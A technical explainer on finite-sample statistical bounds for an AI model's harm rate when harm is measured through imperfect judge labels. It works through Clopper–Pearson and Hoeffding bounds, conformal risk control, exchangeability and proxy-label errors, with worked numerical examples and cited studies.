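# Finite-sample bounds on a deployed model's harm rate when harm is seen only through an imperfect proxy

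## What is being bounded, and why the harm label is missing

A harm-rate bound is a statistical claim about a deployed AI model, such as that at most 1% of its outputs cause harm, with 95% confidence. Manufacturers use the same long-established mathematics to bound the share of defective parts in a production run. The bound has a finite-sample guarantee if the stated confidence holds for the number of examples the developer collected, rather than only as the sample grows indefinitely.

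It is hard to establish whether a chatbot's answer harmed the person who read it, so developers usually rely on a proxy label from a classifier or a second language model. The bound then applies to the rate at which answers are labeled harmful. What it implies about the actual harm rate depends on the errors in those labels.

### The harm rate and its unit

Let H = 1 if a model output is truly harmful and H = 0 otherwise. The harm rate, θ = P(H = 1), is the fraction of outputs that are truly harmful, under a stated definition of harm and a stated population of uses. Changing either the definition or the population can change θ.

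The model being bounded includes its sampling settings, because these can affect how often it gives harmful answers. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to a single prompt from one language model and saw no harmful answers at a temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) of 0.7, but four at 1.0. Their paper, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bounds the chance of harm for one fixed prompt, whereas θ is the harm rate over the whole population of prompts. If a model always answers 96% of prompts safely and gives a harmful answer half the time on the other 4%, its harm rate over the population is 2%, but the rate for each prompt is either 0% or 50%.

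The population measured matters just as much. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT per 100,000 turns. They used conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and anything with a file attached. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic. A test set of hard cases is even further from ordinary use. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an automated evaluation scored an updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The remaining 8% does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails its users, because OpenAI chose these conversations for being likely to provoke bad answers.

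The rate also depends on whether it counts users or messages. By the same post's estimates, 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The user rate is seven times the message rate in the first case and five times in the second, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. These figures measure signs in users, not harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

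The share of conversations that contain harm depends on how harmful outputs cluster. Suppose every conversation has ten outputs and 2% of outputs are harmful. If harmful outputs occur independently, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of conversations contain at least one. If they all fall in a few conversations where every output is harmful, the figure is 2%. If no conversation has more than one, it is 20%. A developer who promises "under 2%" without naming the unit could therefore be allowing harm in up to 2% of conversations or up to 20%. Below, the unit is one output unless stated otherwise.

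### Three reasons for a missing label

Sometimes the true label can be obtained but is expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 a contract. A harm label for a chat reply should usually cost far less, but the example shows why expert-labelled sets often have only a few hundred items.

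In other cases, people disagree about the same output. The psychiatrists and psychologists who rated responses for OpenAI agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If each case had a correct answer and two raters erred independently and equally often, that much agreement would mean each erred on roughly 13% to 18% of cases. These cases were serious and difficult, so the error rate would not carry over to everyday traffic, but it is far larger than a harm rate of 2%. Spending more money does not resolve this kind of disagreement. A developer can instead fix a rule in advance, such as the majority vote of three clinicians working from a written definition, and define θ as the harm rate under that rule, though someone who rejects the rule can then reasonably reject the bound.

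The third reason is that harm is often counterfactual. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably indigestion, and he stays at home and gets worse. Whether the answer harmed him depends on what he would have done without it, and nobody can observe that, however much they spend on review.

A trusted label is one the developer accepts as true for the guarantee, usually after careful human review. When labels are expensive, the developer can buy a few. When people disagree about the right label, the developer can stipulate which one counts as true. When the harm is counterfactual, trusted labels may be unobtainable, and a bound then has to rely on assumptions about how the proxy relates to the harm.

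### What a judge's flag rate measures

A proxy label, J, is an observable stand-in for H. The usual source is a judge, meaning a model that reads an output and issues a label or score. J = 1 means that the judge flags the output as harmful. Three numbers describe its behaviour:

- the flag rate r = P(J = 1), the fraction of all outputs it flags;
- the sensitivity s = P(J = 1 | H = 1), the fraction of truly harmful outputs it flags;
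- the false-alarm rate f = P(J = 1 | H = 0), the fraction of harmless outputs it flags.

A flagged output is either harmful or harmless. Harmful outputs make up a fraction θ of the total and the judge flags a share s of them, while harmless ones make up 1 − θ and it flags a share f of those. Adding the two,

r = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive this identity for correct and incorrect answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it in *Noisy but Valid* to turn a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate.

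For example, suppose two judges score a model whose harm rate is θ = 2%. Judge A flags outputs readily, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.04. Judge B flags them less readily, with s = 0.6 and f = 0.001. Out of 100,000 outputs, 2,000 are harmful and 98,000 are not.

| Per 100,000 outputs | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Harmful and missed | 200 | 800 |
| Harmless but flagged | 3,920 | 98 |
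| All flagged | 5,720 | 1,298 |
| Flag rate r | 5.7% | 1.3% |

Judge A's flag rate is almost three times the true harm rate, and Judge B's is about two thirds of it. B is more dangerous for a safety claim because its errors make the model look safer than it is, even though it does better on the usual scores. It is right on 99.1% of outputs, against 95.9% for A, and 92% of its flags are correct, against 31% for A.

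Subtracting θ from both sides of the identity gives the flag rate's error, r − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ, which is the rate of false alarms minus the rate of misses. The two cancel when θ = f/(f + 1 − s), and the flag rate overstates harm below that threshold and understates it above. Lee and colleagues give the general form of this threshold. For Judge A it is 29%, so A overstates the harm rate of any model a developer would consider releasing. For Judge B it is 0.25%, so the direction of B's error depends on the model being judged. B understates the harm rate of a model with θ = 2% but would overstate that of a model with θ = 0.1%.

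A larger sample doesn't correct either judge's errors. It estimates r more precisely, but r is not the harm rate. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues drew 1,000 test items for a judge that misread 30% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones. Confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors happened to offset each other. The published rates for ChatGPT have the same limitation. Williams and colleagues obtained all their misbehaviour labels from GPT-5 graders, using procedures they describe as validated but possibly imperfect, so their figures per 100,000 turns are flag rates.

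### An upper bound from trusted labels

Without judges, a developer can bound θ by drawing n outputs at random from the population, obtaining a trusted label for each, and counting the k harmful ones. An upper confidence bound U is a number computed from n and k such that P(θ ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ for every value of θ. Here δ is the chance of error that the developer accepts, 5% in all the examples below. The probability is over the random draw of outputs, so if the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, U would be below θ in at most about 5% of the repetitions.

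The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, takes U to be the value of θ at which a count as low as k would have probability δ. It solves

Σ C(n, j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j = 0, …, k.

When the sample contains no harmful outputs, this simplifies to (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so U = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 300 examples without harm, U is 0.99%, close to the shortcut 3/n. For 20 harmful outputs in 1,000, it is about 2.9%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, use the same arithmetic to calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled conversations. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits δ between a lower and an upper limit and would raise U for 0 in 300 to 1.2%. Their formulas require labels from a "safety oracle", which they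 allow to be a trained classifier. If a classifier supplies the labels, the sampling bound applies to r, not θ.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a second bound. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1, such as a graded severity score, and in its simple form it adds a fixed margin to the observed rate:

U = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The margin depends only on n, so it has to be wide enough for a rate near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. For a rare harm, most of that width is unnecessary. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) present this form only as an illustration. They also give a tighter version of the inequality, which reduces exactly to the Clopper–Pearson formula when there are zero events. For losses that are always 0 or 1, they say the exact binomial bound is the most precise and recommend always using it.

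| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 0 in 300 | 20 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.99% | 2.9% |
| Hoeffding, tighter form | 0.99% | 3.3% |
| Hoeffding, simple form | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 2.7% |

With the simple form a developer would need about 15,000 harmless examples in a row to get below 1%. The exact bound needs 299.

The last row is the textbook method, k/n plus 1.645 estimated standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes what happens as n grows and guarantees nothing at any particular n. When the sample contains no harm, the estimated standard error is zero, and so is the bound. Bowyer and colleagues point to this collapse as a sign of broader problems with small evaluations. The bound can also be too low when the sample does contain harm. If θ is 1% and n is 300, the normal bound falls below θ whenever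 the sample contains zero or one harmful outputs, which happens 20% of the time, four times the error rate the developer agreed to.

Collecting a larger sample does not reliably fix this either. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) computed how often the two-sided 95% version contains a true rate of 0.5%. This coverage rises to 94.5% at n = 591, then falls to 79.2% at n = 592. With the extra observation, the interval from a sample with exactly one event ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one event.

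Both Brown and colleagues and Bowyer and colleagues nonetheless recommend other intervals over Clopper–Pearson, chiefly Wilson's (a better approximation) and Bayesian ones, because the exact interval is wider than it needs to be. That advice suits error bars that should be right on average, but it suits a safety guarantee less well. Brown and colleagues report that the coverage of the Wilson interval and of their preferred Bayesian one drops sharply at some values very close to zero, which is where an acceptable harm rate lies. The exact bound is wider because it keeps its confidence level for every θ.

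Every row of the table also assumes independent draws, though conformal methods need only exchangeability, the weaker condition that shuffling the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If harmful outputs cluster within conversations, 300 outputs from 30 conversations are not 300 independent draws, and the true uncertainty can be much greater than the formula gives.

### False certification and power

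A developer usually has a limit α on the harm rate it will tolerate. Suppose it certifies the model when U ≤ α. False certification means certifying a model whose true harm rate θ exceeds α. If U is a valid bound, this happens with probability at most δ, because it requires U < θ. Power is the probability of certifying a model that is safe. Feng and colleagues treat the problem as a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe. False certification is then the Type I error. The Type II error is failing to certify a safe model, which keeps a useful model off the market.

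A valid procedure can have very little power. With α = 1% and 300 trusted labels, the developer can certify only if none of the 300 labeled cases is harmful, since a single harmful case raises U to about 1.6%. The model in the running example, with θ = 2%, passes this test 0.2% of the time. But a model with θ = 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time, and one with θ = 0.1% passes 74% of the time. Under the simple Hoeffding bound, none of these models could pass.

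Suppose the developer uses the judges' labels without correction and sets α at 1.5%, so the model with θ = 2% should fail. In 1,000 outputs, Judge B typically flags 13, which gives an exact upper bound of about 2.1% on its flag rate, and the developer does not certify the model. In 10,000 outputs, it typically flags 130, and the bound is about 1.5%, right at the limit. In a million outputs, the bound is about 1.3%, and the developer certifies the model almost every time, even though the nominal risk of false certification is still 5%. The developer typically avoids this error with 1,000 outputs only because the margin of error happens to be larger than the judge's bias.

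Judge A errs in the other direction. If α is 3%, the same model should pass, but a large sample puts the bound near 5.7%, so the test's power is practically zero. Judge A would flag 4% of outputs even from a model that never did any harm.

### Measuring a harm rate and controlling it

So far the model has been fixed and the task has been to measure its harm rate. If the rate is 2% and the limit is 1%, more measurement won't lower it. The alternative is to control the rate with a gate, a rule that releases an output only if its score passes a threshold. A gate can always meet the limit, in the worst case by withholding everything, but gates differ in how much they release. In this setting, power also means the share of safe outputs that the gate releases.

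Judge A is a poor measure of harm, worse than Judge B, but it works fairly well as a gate and stops more harm than Judge B does. A gate that withholds whatever Judge A flags lets through 200 harmful outputs in every 100,000, or 0.2%, and releases 96% of the safe ones. A gate built on Judge B lets through 800 harmful outputs in every 100,000 and releases 99.9% of the safe ones. The 0.2% figure depends on H and cannot be checked using Judge A's own labels, because the gate releases only outputs that Judge A did not flag.

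Control also requires more careful statistics, because the developer wants a guarantee about a setting chosen using the same data. Suppose a developer tests twenty prompts for the same model, each on its own 300 examples, and every prompt has a true harm rate of 1%. Any one prompt has a 4.9% chance of showing no harm, which would give a bound just under 1%. The chance that at least one of the twenty shows no harm is 63%, and the developer would pick that prompt. *Prompt Risk Control* addresses this choice of prompt, using rigorous upper bounds on several measures of risk instead of the raw validation result.

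A threshold can be chosen without correcting for the number of settings tried, provided the true risk can only rise as the threshold loosens. Bates and colleagues start from the strictest setting, where the risk is zero, and loosen the threshold only as long as the upper bound stays below α at every setting along the way. An ordinary bound at each setting is then enough, and the harm rate at the chosen setting exceeds α with probability at most δ. Prompts have no such natural order, so they need a correction. The simplest valid one is to compute each of the twenty bounds at an error level of δ/20, which raises the bound for 300 harmless examples from 1% to 2%.

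## Exchangeability and conformal calibration when harm can be labelled

Suppose a developer has 500 outputs with trusted labels, and a judge that gives every output a safety score V, which is higher when the output looks safer. The developer wants a gate that releases an output only when V is above a threshold t, and wants at most 2% of all outputs to be both harmful and released. In conformal calibration, the developer chooses t based on how a new output would rank among the labelled ones. This works for any judge, however inaccurate, and for any distribution of scores and harms, provided the new output is exchangeable with the labelled ones.

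### What exchangeability requires

Let Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁ be a sequence of examples, each consisting of an output, its score and its true label. The first n are the calibration set, which the developer held out from training, and the last is a new output whose label is unknown. The sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Someone who received all n + 1 examples in shuffled order could then do no better than chance at guessing which one was new.

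Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but examples can be exchangeable without being independent. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe two ways this can happen, one of which is sampling without replacement. Suppose a log holds 100 outputs, two of them harmful, and the developer draws two at random. Each has a 2% chance of being harmful, but if the first is harmful, the chance for the second falls to 1 in 99.

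Outputs can also be exchangeable without being independent when they come from a mixture. Suppose a jailbreak circulates on some days and not on others, and the calibration outputs and the new output all come from one randomly chosen day. A harmful output then makes further harm more likely, because it is evidence that the jailbreak is circulating that day, but every order of the outputs remains equally likely. If the calibration outputs come from Monday and the new one from Tuesday, exchangeability can fail. Shafer and Vovk (2007) note in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* that exchangeable variables all have the same distribution, so any drift between calibration and deployment breaks exchangeability.

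### The rank argument

Write Wᵢ = Vᵢ if output i is harmful and Wᵢ = −∞ if it is harmless. For a new output, count the harmful calibration outputs that look at least as safe, and compute

p = (1 + number of i ≤ n with Wᵢ ≥ Vₙ₊₁) / (n + 1).

This is a conformal p-value for the hypothesis that the new output is harmful. A small p means few known harmful outputs looked as safe as this one. If the gate releases an output only when p ≤ α, the chance that a new output is both harmful and released is at most α.

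To prove this, suppose first that the developer knew the new label and could compute Wₙ₊₁. If all n + 1 values of W are ranked from highest to lowest and there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new example equally likely to hold any rank, so it is in the top k with probability k/(n + 1). Its rank divided by n + 1 is therefore at most α with probability at most α. The bound still holds with ties, because the count includes every tied value and so ties can only make p larger.

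The developer does not know the new output's label. But if the output is harmful, then Wₙ₊₁ = Vₙ₊₁, and p equals the rank divided by n + 1. A harmful output can therefore get p ≤ α only if it is in the top α(n + 1) ranks, which happens with probability at most α. If the output is harmless, releasing it does no harm.

The p-value depends on how the output compares with known harms. It is not the probability that the output is harmful, and an output with p = 1% could be almost certainly safe or quite likely harmful.

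A variant uses only the harmful calibration outputs and divides by their number plus one. This bounds the share of harmful outputs that are released, P(released | H = 1), and requires exchangeability only among the harmful outputs. With 99 harmful calibration outputs, a gate that releases a new output only if at most four of them look at least as safe as it does will release at most 5% of harmful outputs on average.

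A developer with a batch of outputs may care more about the share of harmful outputs among those it releases. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, developed a method for controlling this share, now known as conformal selection. The developer computes a p-value for each of the m outputs, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m. Releasing the k outputs with the smallest p-values keeps the expected share of harmful ones among them to at most q. This rule is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control false discoveries across many tests.

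With 500 calibration outputs, a batch of 1,000 and q = 2%, the developer can release 800 outputs if at most seven harmful calibration outputs look at least as safe as the least safe of the 800. To release 100, no harmful calibration output can look at least as safe as the least safe of the 100. The p-values depend on each other because they all use the same calibration set, as *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) also points out. Jin and Candès proved that their procedure still controls the false discovery rate.

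### Conformal risk control

In *Conformal Risk Control* (2024), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the argument from yes-or-no errors to graded losses, such as a severity score. The procedure for losses between 0 and 1 is as follows.

1. For each calibration output, define Lᵢ(t), the loss it would cause if the gate's threshold were t. With a 0/1 harm label, Lᵢ(t) = 1 if the output is harmful and Vᵢ > t, and 0 otherwise. The loss must never rise as t rises, and it must be zero when the gate withholds everything.
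2. For each t, add up the losses and compute (L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + 1)/(n + 1).
3. Use the lowest t at which this number is at most α. If there is none, withhold everything.

The extra 1 stands for the new output, which the rule treats as if it were certain to cause the maximum loss.

With n = 500 and α = 2%, the gate can release at most nine harmful calibration outputs, since nine give (9 + 1)/501 = 1.996% and ten give 2.196%. The developer therefore sets t to the score of the tenth-highest-scoring harmful output in the calibration set, so that only the nine harmful outputs above it would pass. This is equivalent to releasing outputs with p ≤ 2%. With fewer than 49 calibration examples, 1/(n + 1) alone is above 2%, so the gate has to withhold everything.

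The proof again starts from a threshold that the developer could not compute. Let t′ be the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 examples, including the new one, is at most α. The rule sets t̂ as if the new example had the largest possible loss, so t̂ is at least as strict as t′. Losses never rise as the gate tightens, so the new output's loss at t̂ is no greater than at t′.

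t′ depends on the n + 1 loss curves but not on their order. Given the set of curves, exchangeability makes the new output's curve equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at t′ is therefore the average of all n + 1 losses at t′, which is at most α. So the expected loss at t̂ is at most α too.

The requirement that losses never rise as the gate tightens is essential. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that violate it, for which the same rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. The harmful share of released outputs, a natural measure of harm, can also rise as the gate tightens. Suppose a loose gate releases 500 outputs, ten of them harmful, and a tighter one releases 100, five of them harmful. The tighter gate halves the number of harmful releases, but the harmful share rises from 2% to 5%.

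The 2% guarantee therefore applies to harmful releases as a share of all outputs that reach the gate. If the gate releases a quarter of those outputs, up to 8% of what users see could be harmful. A developer who publishes the 2% figure should state its denominator.

### One calibration set or the average over many

Conformal risk control bounds the risk averaged over both the new output and the calibration set. A developer usually calibrates once and then runs the same gate on millions of outputs. As Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, the error rate with a fixed calibration set varies around the target, depending on which set was drawn.

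For the 500-example gate, the variation in the true harm rate is easy to calculate if the draws are independent, scores have no ties and the ungated model's harm rate is well above 2%. Let t* be the threshold at which exactly 2% of all outputs would be harmful and released. The calibrated gate is looser than t* exactly when at most nine calibration outputs are harmful and score above t*. That number is binomial, with 500 trials and a 2% chance each, and is nine or lower 46% of the time, so 46% of calibration sets give a gate whose true rate is over the 2% limit. For 90% of calibration sets, the true rate is between 1.1% and 3.1%.

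The same spread appears in experiments. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a tumour-segmentation model on 1,000 random splits of their data, with a limit of 10% on the average share of tumour pixels missed. That share had a mean of 9.87% over the splits, as the theory requires, but its standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

This guarantee bounds the harm rate averaged over calibration sets. For a single calibrated threshold, the long-run harm rate can stay above that bound forever. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use conformal risk control to decide when a language model should hand a choice to a more cautious "Guardian". They overstate the result by describing it as a guarantee that the long-run frequency of undesirable events stays within a quota.

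The alternative is a guarantee like the one Bates and colleagues give for risk-controlling prediction sets, which requires that P(R(t̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. Here R(t) is the expected loss of a gate with threshold t, and the probability is over the calibration draw. For one threshold fixed in advance, this allows far fewer harmful releases. If the true rate were 2%, four or fewer harmful releases would occur 2.8% of the time and five or fewer 6.5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the developer can accept only four. The same limit holds for a threshold chosen from the data if a stricter gate can never do more harm and the developer loosens the gate from the strictest setting, stopping at the first failure.

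| 500 calibration outputs, 2% limit | Average guarantee | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful releases allowed in calibration | 9 | 4 |
| Average true rate of the resulting gate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Range of true rates in 90% of cases | 1.1% to 3.1% | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| Chance that the true rate is above 2% | 46% | 2.8% |
| Fewest calibration outputs that can pass | 49 | 149 |

The difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 5,000 outputs, the two allowances are 99 and 83.

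*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) obtains the high-probability guarantee without assuming that risk falls as the gate tightens. For each candidate setting, the developer tests the hypothesis that its risk is above α. A small p-value is evidence that the setting is safe. The developer then corrects for the number of tests, so that the chance of certifying even one unsafe setting is at most δ. It can then deploy any certified setting, even if it uses the same data to choose the one that releases the most.

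Correcting for 20 thresholds by dividing δ equally among them reduces the number of harmful releases allowed from four to one. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, tests each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

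Because these tests do not need a monotone loss, they can also bound the harmful share of released outputs. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a fixed sequence for this, over a grid of 200 thresholds. The minimum share of outputs that a gate must withhold depends on the quality of its score. For a limit of 2% at 95% confidence, at least 149 calibration outputs must pass the threshold, even if none of them is harmful. The sequence therefore cannot begin at a threshold so strict that almost nothing passes.

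A developer who makes a public claim about one gate should use the high-probability guarantee, since the claim concerns the particular calibration set it drew. The average guarantee makes more sense for a company that calibrates hundreds of separate gates for different customers and wants to limit total harm. It also needs only exchangeability, whereas Bates and colleagues and the *Learn then Test* paper assume independent draws.

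Both guarantees are marginal, so they hold on average over the whole population of uses and not for each individual output, as *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains for prediction sets. If 5% of questions are about drug doses, and the gate releases harmful answers to 40% of those and to no others, the overall harm rate is 2%, but someone who asks about a dose faces a 40% risk.

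### Where exchangeability fails

Calibration data often include repeated outputs from the same users, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the 500 calibration outputs come from 25 users with 20 outputs each, and that all of a user's outputs have the same score and label. Harmful outputs then come in blocks of 20, so a rule that allows at most nine harmful calibration outputs must block them all. An output from a 26th user can still be harmful and score higher than every harmful calibration output, with probability up to 1/26, so the guarantee is 3.8% rather than 2%.

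The developer can fix this by treating each user as one example, with a loss equal to the average over that user's outputs. The gate then needs at least 49 users before it can release anything at a 2% limit. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *CARE*, with a system that marks sentences in AI-written medical summaries for clinicians to check. They split their documents at random, which made calibration and test documents exchangeable, but some patients could appear in both sets. They found that at most 1.2% of documents were likely repeats, and removing them changed the measured risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. This check was useful because a random split alone cannot show how a system will perform on new patients.

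The proof covers a threshold computed from the calibration set with the conformal rule, but not a judge prompt chosen on the same data. Suppose the developer tries 20 prompts on the 500 calibration outputs and keeps the one whose gate releases the most. The calibration outputs influenced that choice and the new output did not, so their roles are no longer symmetric. The developer should choose the prompt on separate data, which can come from a different population, and then calibrate once. To keep adjusting the gate as labels arrive, it needs other methods, such as betting-based tests.

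Changes after calibration can be just as damaging. Bedi and colleagues calibrated a threshold for flagging important omissions, then added a second, uncalibrated condition that a sentence had to meet to be flagged. The average share of omissions that the system failed to flag was meant to stay below 15%, but it rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset, because the extra condition removed flags that had been included in the calibration. In a release gate, the equivalent would be an exception that lets extra outputs through. Adding a rule that only withholds more outputs cannot increase the number of harmful releases.

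Calibration prompts from red-teamers (people who try to provoke harmful answers) are clearly not exchangeable with ordinary traffic. For the resulting gate to be merely too strict, red-team prompts must lead to harmful releases at least as often as ordinary ones do at the chosen threshold. There is no general reason to expect this, even though red-team prompts are harder.

Red-teamers concentrate on the attacks they know, and a judge may catch those easily while missing a subtly wrong medical answer to a sincere question. Weighted calibration can correct for some such differences, but only if the developer knows how the two populations differ.

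A judge that changes midway through calibration causes a subtler failure. Suppose the developer scored the first 250 outputs with one version of the judge and the other 250 with a newer version, which also scores everything in deployment. If the newer version gives much higher scores, the ten highest-scoring harms all come from the second half. The rule then behaves as if it had only 250 examples but still allows nine harmful releases, so the average rate is 10/251, or 4.0%. Because the trusted labels do not depend on the judge, the developer can keep them, rescore all 500 outputs with the new version and recalibrate. If the model that writes the outputs changes, however, the developer needs new outputs and new labels.

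### A proxy as the score and a proxy as the label

In all of these examples the judge supplies V and careful reviewers supply H. The proofs don't require V to be accurate. If V were random noise and 20% of outputs were harmful, the conformal gate would release about 10% of outputs, because 10% of 20% is the permitted 2%. That gate would be nearly useless, but its guarantee would still hold, since errors in the score reduce only power.

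If calibration uses a judge's label J in place of H, the proof still works, but it guarantees only that P(J = 1 and released) ≤ α, so labelling errors can let the true rate of harmful releases exceed α. Suppose α is 2%, 20% of outputs are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 60%. If its misses are unrelated to V, the true rate can be as high as 2%/0.6, or 3.3%. If it misses exactly those harmful outputs that V also rates as safe, all of them can be released. They make up 8% of all outputs, so the true rate can reach 10%.

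Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested the effect of worsening only the score. They took 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for studying toxic text, and sampled 40 answers to each from LLaMA 2 7B. After filtering for quality and variety, they kept up to 32 answers per prompt. An answer passes their gate if its machine toxicity score is below a threshold. The loss for a prompt is the highest human toxicity score among the answers that pass, so tightening the gate never raises it.

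They targeted the tail of this loss, such as its average over the worst 10% of prompts, and set limits between 0.15 and 0.35 at 95% confidence. For a 0/1 harm label, this average is ten times the harm rate, capped at 1, so a limit of 0.2 would correspond to a harm rate of 2%.

Human ratings would have been expensive, so Chen and colleagues simulated them with Detoxify, an existing toxicity classifier. For the machine score, they retrained Detoxify on biased subsets of its data to make three degraded versions. The scores from these versions had rank correlations of 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78 with the simulated human ratings. They used 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and the rest to test it.

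The measured tail risk stayed at or below the limit with all three scorers, apart from small deviations within the margin of error for one of the risk measures. The scorers differed in how many answers the model has to generate, on average, to get one that passes. If a quarter of answers to a prompt pass, for example, that number is four. The number fell as the machine score agreed better with the simulated human score.

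Of their three methods, the one that used the fewest resources has a guarantee only in the limit of a large calibration set, although the paper generally describes its guarantees as finite-sample. The other two have finite-sample guarantees but were more conservative and used more resources. The experiment also had no label error, because the original Detoxify supplied the labels for both calibration and testing. It therefore supports the claim about poor scores but does not test how well Detoxify's labels match human judgement.

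Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5 to label unsupported sentences in medical summaries for calibration, and a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, to score sentences during use. They used conformal risk control to limit the share of documents in which the system missed an unsupported sentence to 15%. When they replaced GPT-5-mini with weaker scorers and recalibrated, this share stayed near or below the limit, but the workload rose because the system flagged more sentences. On summaries of biomedical articles, GPT-5-mini flagged 7.7% of sentences, while a scorer based on text embeddings flagged 55.1%. On two other datasets, a small language model had to flag every sentence.

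They then corrupted the calibration labels and left the test labels alone. When they randomly marked half of the unsupported sentences as supported, the true rate rose above the 15% limit on all five datasets, to between 16.7% and 25.8%. When they mismarked only 10%, it stayed under the limit on all five. The worst result was on one hospital dataset, where the rate rose from 12.8% to 27.1% when the mismarked sentences were concentrated among those the scoring judge also rated as fine. The opposite error, marking supported sentences as unsupported, could only make the system more cautious.

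Errors that the two judges share are therefore the most serious concern, and they are plausible when both judges come from the same model family. On one dataset, GPT-5 missed 19 of the sentences that clinicians had labelled unsupported, and GPT-5-mini gave 7 of those 19 its highest score for support.

*Conformal Arbitrage* bounds a loss that Overman and Bayati define by the Guardian's scores, so the meaning of the bound depends on where those scores come from. Their safety test used 500 calibration prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with severity labels for harmful answers, and the Guardian chose the answer with the less severe label. The bound was therefore as trustworthy as those labels. If a safety model replaced this Guardian, the same theorem would limit only the loss that the model detects.

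## Conservative proxies and why they preserve the guarantee

Errors in a judge's labels can invalidate a harm guarantee only when the judge misses harm. A conservative proxy flags every harmful case, and possibly some harmless ones, so J ≥ H in every case. Any upper bound on the rate of flagged outputs is therefore also an upper bound on the rate of harmful ones. This holds even for harms that nobody can observe, as long as some observable event occurs whenever the harm does.

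### From the flag rate to the harm rate

For a fixed model, the argument has two premises:

1. The proxy flags every harmful output, so J = 1 whenever H = 1.
2. U is a valid upper confidence bound on the flag rate r, computed from a random sample of outputs.

By premise 1, the harmful outputs are a subset of the flagged ones, so θ ≤ r. By premise 2, r ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ. Therefore θ ≤ U with at least that probability. This holds for any sample size and requires no trusted labels.

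Premise 1 means that s = 1 in the identity r = f + (s − f)θ, so r − θ = f(1 − θ) and the flag rate is never below the harm rate. Suppose Judge C flags every harmful output and 4% of harmless ones. A model with θ = 2% then has a flag rate of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.92%. If Judge C flags 59 outputs in a sample of 1,000, the exact upper bound is about 7.3%, which is valid but more than three times the true harm rate. False alarms also reduce a gate's power. A formula in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* implies that keeping the flagged share of released outputs to 2% requires withholding at least 4% of all outputs.

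Testing a judge cannot establish premise 1. If a judge catches all 300 harmful outputs in a test, its sensitivity could still be as low as 99.0% at 95% confidence. The premise needs a reason why a miss is impossible, such as a mathematical proof or the definition of the harm.

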